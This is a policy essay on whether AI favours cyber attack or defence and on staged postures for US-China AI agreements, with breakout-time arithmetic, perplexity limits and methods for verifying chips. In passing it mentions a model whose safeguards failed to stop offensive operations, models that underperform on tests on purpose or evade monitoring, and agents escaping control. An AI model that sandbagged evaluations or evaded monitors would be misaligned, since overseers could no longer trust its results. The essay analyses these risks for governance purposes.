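General improvement had added 57 points, and removing the material took away fewer than 10 of them. The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires ordinary programming skill, such as reading code closely and testing ideas until one works. Removing this skill would make a company's product worse. The cuts also made little difference to hackers, who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

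Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this had not worked well for K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most capable model for security work in June 2026, only to defenders whose identity it has verified, according to SecurityWeek. This model is also better at attacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5. It scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Checking users may keep the model away from criminals, but a foreign government would probably assume that American intelligence agencies could get it.

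### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Even if the same model can be used for both attack and defence, it may help one side more than the other. Much of the research on this question goes back to Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, in both ground invasions and computer security.

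As a simplified example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |

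If the defender repairs everything it finds, better tools on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. If it repairs only half of what it finds, the attacker's stock of usable flaws keeps growing. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because two sides with similar models would often find the same flaws, which helps a defender who repairs them quickly.

So the balance depends heavily on repair, where the evidence is mixed. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 61 per cent, about four-fifths of those it found. But a repair protects people only once they install it. By June 2026 OpenAI considered repair the bottleneck because its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch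 the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

Lohn examined nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single overall answer. The common argument for the attacker is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attempt. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this by having AI agents attack and defend computers in live contests. When the defenders also had to keep their services running, as real defenders do, the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant. This result counts against the view that the attacker must win, though it does not prove that the two sides were equal.

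*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders with privileged access to the best models could automate much of their defence, while poorer organisations and states fall further behind. Even a great power has many weak organisations, including small hospitals and local water companies, so a rival that could not get into its defence ministry might still be able to cut off a city's water.

The balance between attack and defence may differ in other fields. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives as a reason that a model that is very good at predicting proteins may still not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Mutual defensive superiority may therefore be achievable for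 computer networks but not for biological weapons, even though the same AI programme could contribute to both.

### Parts that can still be defensive

Models and chips are hard to sort into offensive and defensive, but some of their uses are easier to classify. Repairing software is the clearest case, because a repair does not turn a server into a weapon. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme for open-source software, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check the flaws that AI finds before passing them on to a project's maintainers. They then help to write and test the repairs. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part by the launch in June 2026. American and Chinese organisations use much of the same open-source software, so a repair that an American company pays for can protect both, unlike the Red Army's trenches at Kursk, which protected only the Soviet side.

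A published repair does have one offensive use. Hackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the repair. Arghire reports that mass activity against PHP began shortly after the repairs came out. This is a reason to give the repairs to the largest users first, as the PHP Foundation did. Between rival states, it raises the question of whether the other country's users should also get them early.

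Hardening means making a system more difficult to break into, even through undiscovered flaws. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a way to automate this by pitting an attacking AI against a defending one in repeated rounds. The hardened system is defensive, but the process also leaves the state with a well-practised attacking AI. The state could show a rival the hardened system, but it would still have to explain what it does with the attacker.

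Whether monitoring counts as offensive depends on where it takes place. Watching one's own networks for intruders, or one's own AI agents for signs that they are escaping control, is defensive. But Lohn notes that governments also break into rival networks to learn about coming attacks, and use that access to disrupt attacks in progress. The country whose network is breached cannot tell whether the intruder intends to gather information or cause damage.

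Protection itself can be threatening. In 1983 Soviet leaders saw the planned American missile shield as part of a bid for superiority, since a country that is safe from retaliation can attack more freely. A state that secretly hardened its networks while still attacking others would cause the same alarm. Shared repairs largely avoid this because they protect the rival too.

These activities also address some fears better than others. Repairs and hardening protect against attack and against sabotage through computer networks, and monitoring AI agents makes an accident less likely. None of this slows a rival who is pulling ahead. Better security in the leading country's laboratories would make its lead harder to steal or interrupt, so the country behind might have reason to fear even a purely defensive measure.

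## Four staged postures for national AI programmes

A country can repair software and protect its networks while still racing to overtake its rival, so its posture depends more on how quickly it could gain a decisive lead. That speed depends on its chips, data centres and training runs. A scheme like the 1988 one would restrict these step by step, as the four variants restricted tank armies.

Nobody appears to have published a set of staged postures for national AI programmes. Many writers have borrowed ideas for AI from the nuclear age, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys them. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that member states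 regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-members. A rival outside the group would probably see this as a bid for superiority. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues discuss the race as a problem of stability and arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND. None of this literature seems to draw on non-offensive defence. The four postures below are therefore a new construction, modelled on the variants of 1988.

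| Posture | Allowed | Forbidden | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Training at any scale; preparing to sabotage the other side | Nothing | Data centres and their power supply, but not training methods, unreleased models or plans for sabotage |
| Paused race | Training below an agreed limit; any number of chips; all research | Runs above the limit | The chips and, with inspectors, roughly what they are doing |
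| Restoration only | Training below the limit; a locked reserve of chips for matching a violation | Larger reserves; going beyond the violator's level | The size of the reserve and whether it is still locked |
| Incapacity | Running approved models; small training runs | Large groups of connected chips and the facilities for them | The absence of large facilities, though not of small hidden ones |

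They correspond, in order, to immediate counteroffensive, the Kursk variant, expulsion only and tactical defence. As in 1988, both sides adopt the same posture.

### The open race

In an open race, both countries train the most capable models they can and prepare to outpace or disable each other. This is close to the present situation. A June 2026 Hoover Institution paper describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Only money and physical resources constrain them, and the paper finds little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

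A rival can see much of such a programme. Satellites show large data centres and their cooling equipment and power lines, and chip purchases leave commercial records. But a hacking tool hidden in the rival's own network or a better training method could matter more than any building, and neither appears in a satellite image. Cautious governments will assume the other side has both.

Some analysts prefer the race to any agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so much in it. A common argument against agreements is that a democracy would keep its promises while its rival trained AI models in secret.

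*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, defeats its own purpose. It adopts the assumptions behind the case for racing, that states mainly want security and understand that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a country that sees its rival about to succeed has a strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary.

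In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

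MAIM is meant to produce restraint, but it requires the same capabilities as an open race. A state that wants to be able to disable a data centre at short notice has to gain access to its networks beforehand. If the other side discovers the intrusion, it cannot tell whether the purpose is to enforce restraint or to help the intruding state win. The tank armies in East Germany created the same uncertainty.

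*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides but doubts it would stay stable. If better surveillance and security made AI projects very hard to sabotage, the deterrent would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks. A government would then have to choose between letting a nuclear-armed rival pull ahead and bombing it.

This objection also shows how far MAIM is from mutual defensive superiority, because MAIM works only while each side's data centres remain vulnerable. A country that protected its data centres well would weaken the deterrent.

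American policy may be moving towards protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing American models or sabotaging AI infrastructure. The government would plan its responses in detail, mostly in secret, and publish a shorter, deliberately less specific warning. The suggested responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. If both powers followed this advice and it worked, there would be less sabotage, but also less of the restraint that fear of sabotage is meant to produce under MAIM.

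### The paused race and its breakout time

In a paused race, both countries keep their training runs below an agreed limit but give up nothing they would need to resume. They can buy chips, build data centres, improve their training methods and prepare the code and data for the next large run. Compute caps, which limit the computation used for training, belong here if they don't restrict how many chips a country holds. Some advocates would forbid runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and any single system faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Even at full speed, the fastest permitted system would need about 116 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed cap would delay large runs if inspectors can enforce it on the equipment itself.

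The danger of this posture depends on the breakout time, which is easy to estimate for a single run:

breakout time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their top speed. Utilisation is the share of that top speed they achieve in practice. Suppose the agreed limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and one side decides to do a run of 10²⁷. It has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. A million of these chips would take about 29 days at the same utilisation.

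The estimate leaves out the time to prepare the run and deploy the finished model. But in a paused race most of the preparation is legal. Engineers could also continue training a model that had already reached the limit, which would save a tenth of the computation. A state that relied on sabotage to stop a million-chip run would have about four weeks to notice it, decide what to do and act.

More efficient training shortens these times further. Suppose that the computation needed for a model of a given ability falls to a third every year, which is close to estimates for language models up to 2023. If nobody buys another chip, the breakout times are as follows:

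| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed for an equally capable model | With 100,000 chips | With a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 1 day |

Shortly after the second year, the computation needed falls below 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that only a violator could have trained at the start can now be trained legally, although the limit has not changed. To keep its original effect, the limit would have to fall by two thirds every year. The two governments would have to agree on each reduction, using efficiency estimates that their laboratories have good reason to keep secret.

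Recent figures suggest this problem already exists. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier of AI, and that some used far less compute. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of them. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research. Since June, Anthropic had recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

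A lower threshold would cover many more facilities. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, whereas a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a million chips in the same time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One of them, Plan A, rested on the assumption that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fair correction, but it helps only until other developers can train equally strong models with less compute.

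Unused improvements also accumulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this an overhang. Laboratories barred from larger training runs still have a reason to look for better methods, and whoever breaks the limit can apply all of them at once. The methods can also spread through spying or leaks. A long pause could therefore end in a very fast race. The paper still favours a pause, because the time gained may outweigh the harm from later acceleration, and because the limit may last or rise only gradually.

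### Measuring a model instead of its computation

If computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, the limit could apply to the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). His chosen measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. For a given text, its log-perplexity is

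average of −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The better the predictions, the lower the number. Researchers also call it pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

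The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that it accounts for better training methods. A laboratory that learns to reach the same score with a third of the computation is just as close to the limit as before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for this reason thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computation alone.

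The limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The rates are uncertain because OpenAI measured only 13 models, on a fairly small sample of its own code.

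On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into a broader proposal. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. A treaty between states would consist mostly of provisions on these three points.

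Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's post on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives a more awkward example, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a falling limit would have stopped the weaker model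 first.

OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan here. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that public models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best public models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also held for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially if reinforcement learning were their main remaining way to make progress.

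Kaplan's second objection is that developers could, with almost no effort, make their scores worse without making their models weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be very capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would need access to the training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

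Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model divides a text into 1,000 tokens and averages a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. A second model that predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 1,300 tokens would average 800 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.62. The second model would appear to be far beyond Pachocki's 0.68 without being any better than the first. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

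The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable models without exceeding the limit.

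Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what rival governments fear, but harder to confirm, since a developer can train a model to do badly on a test. It would be sensible for two states to limit several things at once. An outsider can estimate computation from chips and electricity, perplexity takes account of more efficient pretraining, and capability tests detect some of the progress made after pretraining.

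### Restoration only

Under the restoration-only posture, each country trains below the limit and keeps a locked reserve of chips. If one country breaks the limit, the other may unlock its reserve, train a model as good as the violator's and then stop. Nobody seems to have proposed this posture for AI, although parts of other proposals would be useful for it.

Other responses to a violation work less well. The violator could promise to delete the new model, but it could keep a copy, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. The injured side could disable the violator's data centres, but it would need the means of attack that make an open race dangerous. Matching the violator is less threatening, although it leaves both countries with more capable models than the agreement allowed.

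The size of the reserve a country needs depends on how soon it discovers a violation. Suppose the violator secretly uses 100,000 chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that will finish on day 289, and the other side wants to finish an equal run on the same day.

| Day of discovery | Days left | Chips needed in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 189 | 153,000 |
| 200 | 89 | 324,000 |
| 260 | 29 | 986,000 |

A country that expects to discover a violation late therefore needs a very large reserve. With 986,000 chips, it could also make a forbidden run of its own in 29 days, so to its rival the arrangement would look much like a paused race. A country that expects to discover a violation earlier can keep a smaller reserve, but even with 153,000 chips it could overtake the violator if it ran them for long enough.

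Hardware could help to limit how much computation the reserve performs. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a digital licence to run, with each licence covering a fixed amount of computation. After a violation, the reserve might receive licences for 10²⁷ FLOP and no more. This would be like giving an army enough fuel to reach its own border but not the enemy's capital. The limit would be stricter than any on the United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, but only if the owner could not remove the licence requirement or issue its own licences.

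Restoring the earlier balance is the hardest of the four postures to define. An army that expels an invader can stop at the border, but the earlier balance between two AI programmes can mean several things. If it means equal computation, the side with better methods will still end up ahead. If it means equally capable models, the responding side has to know how good the violator's model is, which the violator will try to hide. And if one country was six months ahead before the violation, it is unclear whether restoring the balance means restoring its lead.

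The capabilities of the new model would also be uncertain until its developers had trained and tested it. A commander can watch his leading troops approach the border, but a laboratory might learn only afterwards that it had gone too far. The laboratory could use perplexity to decide when to stop pretraining, but, as Kaplan's figures show, two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. If a government went somewhat beyond its rival, the two could honestly disagree about whether this was a safety margin or a new violation. For an open race, a paused race or incapacity, negotiators can at least write down in advance how much computation or equipment each side may have, but restoration only also requires a rule for a future event that neither side can describe precisely.

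### Incapacity

Incapacity means that neither country has the chips, connections or facilities for a forbidden training run. Both could still run approved models and train small ones. As under a purely tactical defence, each country would mainly check that the other lacks the means for an attack, in this case the means for a forbidden run.

One way to achieve this is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. In a design called a fixed set, each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group chosen in advance. A group of 1,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier example would need 79 years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But if efficiency again triples every year, after four years the same group could train an equally capable model in just under a year. Incapacity gives much more time than a paused race, but it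 is not a permanent solution.

One of the strictest treaty drafts, written in 2025 to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common chip for training AI, to be in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 16 hidden H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same chips could match the result in under seven months.

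The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This addresses the cause of the decay, but inspectors can count chips in a building, whereas a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes. The research ban also depends on governments enforcing it against their own scientists, so part of the posture would again depend on those governments' intentions.

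Limits on connections also work less well against reinforcement learning. Much of its computation consists of a model attempting tasks many times, and machines with only slow connections can share this work. The work may also look much like ordinary use. If developers make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, a chip that cannot be used in a large pretraining run may still help to produce a dangerous model.

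Incapacity would also greatly disrupt civilian use of AI, because the same data centres that train models also run them for hospitals, companies and private users. A country could keep some of this use by running existing models on small, separate groups of chips, but this would probably be slower and more expensive, and the largest models might not fit. Restricting only new chips would be less disruptive but would leave millions of unrestricted ones in use. The two governments would have to collect these, destroy them or wait for them to wear out.

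In return, both countries would gain a much longer breakout time. A violator would have to obtain chips and build a data centre before it could begin a run, which would probably take a year or more if it had no hidden stock. The delay would be shorter if chip factories kept making unrestricted chips for other customers, much as the tank factories at the end of the Cold War could have equipped new divisions. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need the cooperation of Taiwan's government, which Beijing does not recognise.

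## Verifying the steps and deciding who moves first

Before moving from one AI posture to the next, each government would want evidence that the other was moving too. The evidence it needs changes with each step.

| Step | What each side must confirm | Methods usable now | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race to paused race | The other side has declared all its large data centres, and no run in them exceeds the limit | Satellites, power records, inspectors, whistleblowers | Monitoring devices in or beside the chips; re-running samples of declared work |
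| Paused race to restoration only | The number of chips in use, and that the reserve is switched off | Inspectors and cameras | Digital licences that chips need in order to run |
| Restoration only to incapacity | No large group of connected chips remains, and new chips go only to monitored sites | Inspectors at chip factories, registers of chips, intelligence agencies | Tamper-proof limits on the connections between chips |

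### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how verification gets harder as the amount of computation needed for a violation shrinks. They find that new chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and if that failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

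Existing chips are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where the chip is.

Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. One image-recognition program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

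A state that broke an agreement would also try to hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. One suggestion is to put them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines this idea because it was unclear whether such sites could be large enough to train leading models, and nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

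How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden chips | Difficulty of finding them | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hard even if nobody conceals them | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless concealed | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
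| 100,000 | Hard to conceal, but possible | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1 million | Roughly the most that could be missing worldwide | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Published treaty proposals set their limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site would need about 100,000 chips to break a 10²⁷ limit within a year, but 1,000 chips could break a 10²⁴ limit in a month, and no known method reliably finds a site that small. As training becomes more efficient each year, the limit has to fall to keep its effect, which makes violations harder to detect.

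### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready for use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. An inspector who sees 100,000 chips running cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions (inference).

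One way to separate the two is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, as in a fixed set. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips whose links to the outside are fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange in an ordinary training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the company's code. Like other limits on connections, it works less well against reinforcement learning.

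Inspectors could also check the data centre's own records. Its operators would log every job, along with a short code computed from the data. The code wouldn't reveal the data, but it would show whether they had later been changed. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random and rerun them in a neutral data centre that both countries had helped to build and secure.

Suppose the operators divide their log into equal blocks and falsify 1 per cent of them. If re-running a false block always exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If the operators falsify only 0.1 per cent, the same 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks. In a data centre with a million chips, 0.1 per cent of the work equals the output of 1,000 chips, so a small violation can be as hard to find inside a declared site as outside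 it.

Power meters could show whether the logged jobs account for all the electricity used, but they have a margin of error. With a 5 per cent margin, the operators of a million chips could hide the work of 50,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits its claims to uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

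Chips could also report on themselves. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most complete view of what a chip does, but a chip that reports to a rival government is also a security risk. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Designing new chips and replacing the old ones would also take years. They prefer separate devices placed in the network between the chips, which can use older, simpler technology that both sides can examine. These might be ready after several months of concentrated work.

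The methods that need the least preparation rely on people. A large training run involves many engineers, and an agreement could offer rewards and protection to those who report a violation. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies could look for evidence. If each of these methods had an even chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, together they would expose seven in eight violations. But a government could weaken all three at once by entrusting the work to a small, loyal team.

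### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, writing the same month, found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but expected that a determined state could get round the verification devices until engineers had built and tested them properly.

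Progress since then has been modest. IFP, an American think tank, reported in 2026 that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technology. If governments wanted a reliable agreement now, they would have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's trial of network devices and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment on racks of H100s and publish the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

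Confirming that a chip is switched off is much easier than confirming that a running chip is doing only permitted work. A paused race keeps all the chips running, so although it is the mildest restriction, it is the hardest to verify inside known sites. Restoration only is easier to verify there because part of the chip stock is locked away. Under incapacity, the main difficulty is finding small hidden sites.

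### How this compares with counting tanks

In some ways chips are easier to monitor than tanks were. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, although this was probably too low. Jonathan Dean's 1988 plan would have required 400 to 500 inspections a year in each alliance, so visiting every large data centre once a year would be a task of similar size. At present a state could not secretly build factories for advanced chips, whereas both alliances had their own tank factories.

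NATO could, however, learn a good deal from a tank count about whether the Soviet army could invade, whereas a chip count shows only the size of a programme. Model weights, unlike tanks, can also be copied quickly. If a spy steals the weights of a finished model, the other country gains the model's abilities without a training run that anyone could detect, and may need only a few chips to use it.

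Nuclear inspection is another precedent, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares inspectors' tools one by one with what AI would require. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples because work with uranium leaves traces, but a training run leaves nothing similar outside the building. Checking the products companies sell would not help much either, since a laboratory can keep its strongest model for internal use.

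Private ownership adds a difficulty that did not arise under the 1990 treaty. Governments owned the tanks and could order their soldiers to admit inspectors, whereas most large AI data centres belong to companies whose models and training methods are very valuable to competitors. Inspectors need to learn enough to detect a violation without obtaining these secrets, which is why so much of the research concerns confidential checks.

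Developers can also weaken an agreement without breaking it. If a company publishes the weights of a model it trained below the limit, anyone can download and improve the model. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading ones. A pause between two governments would therefore have to cover publication, or developers in other countries could gradually catch up with both countries.

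### Who gains from the first step

The leader will prefer a rule that both countries stop training on the same date, and the follower will prefer a common limit. Suppose the leader has just reached the agreed limit and the follower is eight months behind. If both stop on the same day, the leader keeps its eight-month lead. If both may train up to the limit, the follower catches up. The treaty of 1990 set equal ceilings, so the Soviet Union, which had more tanks, had to give up far more of them.

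The leader could pause alone for a while, much as Gorbachev could cut Soviet forces first because he began with so many tanks. The longest safe pause is roughly

lead − time to notice that the rival is catching up − time to resume

If the leader is eight months ahead and needs two months to notice and two to resume, it could stop for four months and still be ahead. The pause would give it time for safety research and give its rival less reason for sabotage. But the estimate depends on the size of the lead, which neither side can measure well because both may have unreleased models. It also assumes that the follower keeps its usual pace, and a secret programme might make it faster. IFP warns that limits on American companies alone could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

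A follower that pauses alone gives up its chance to catch up without making the leader feel safer, since the leader was already ahead. The follower can offer more by accepting inspectors first. If they confirm that it is behind, the leader has less reason to hurry. But their reports could also reveal exactly how weak the follower is, which may be why it would refuse.

Some steps are also easier to reverse than others. A government can end a pause in days and unlock a reserve of chips almost as quickly. It can expel inspectors, but they will keep what they have learned. Destroyed chips take a year or more to replace, and nobody can withdraw published weights or training methods. The two countries would be sensible to begin by declaring their data centres and holding trial inspections, then pause, and destroy chips last. The monitoring equipment should be in place before each limit takes effect,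 just as an army should strengthen its line before it disbands its tank divisions.

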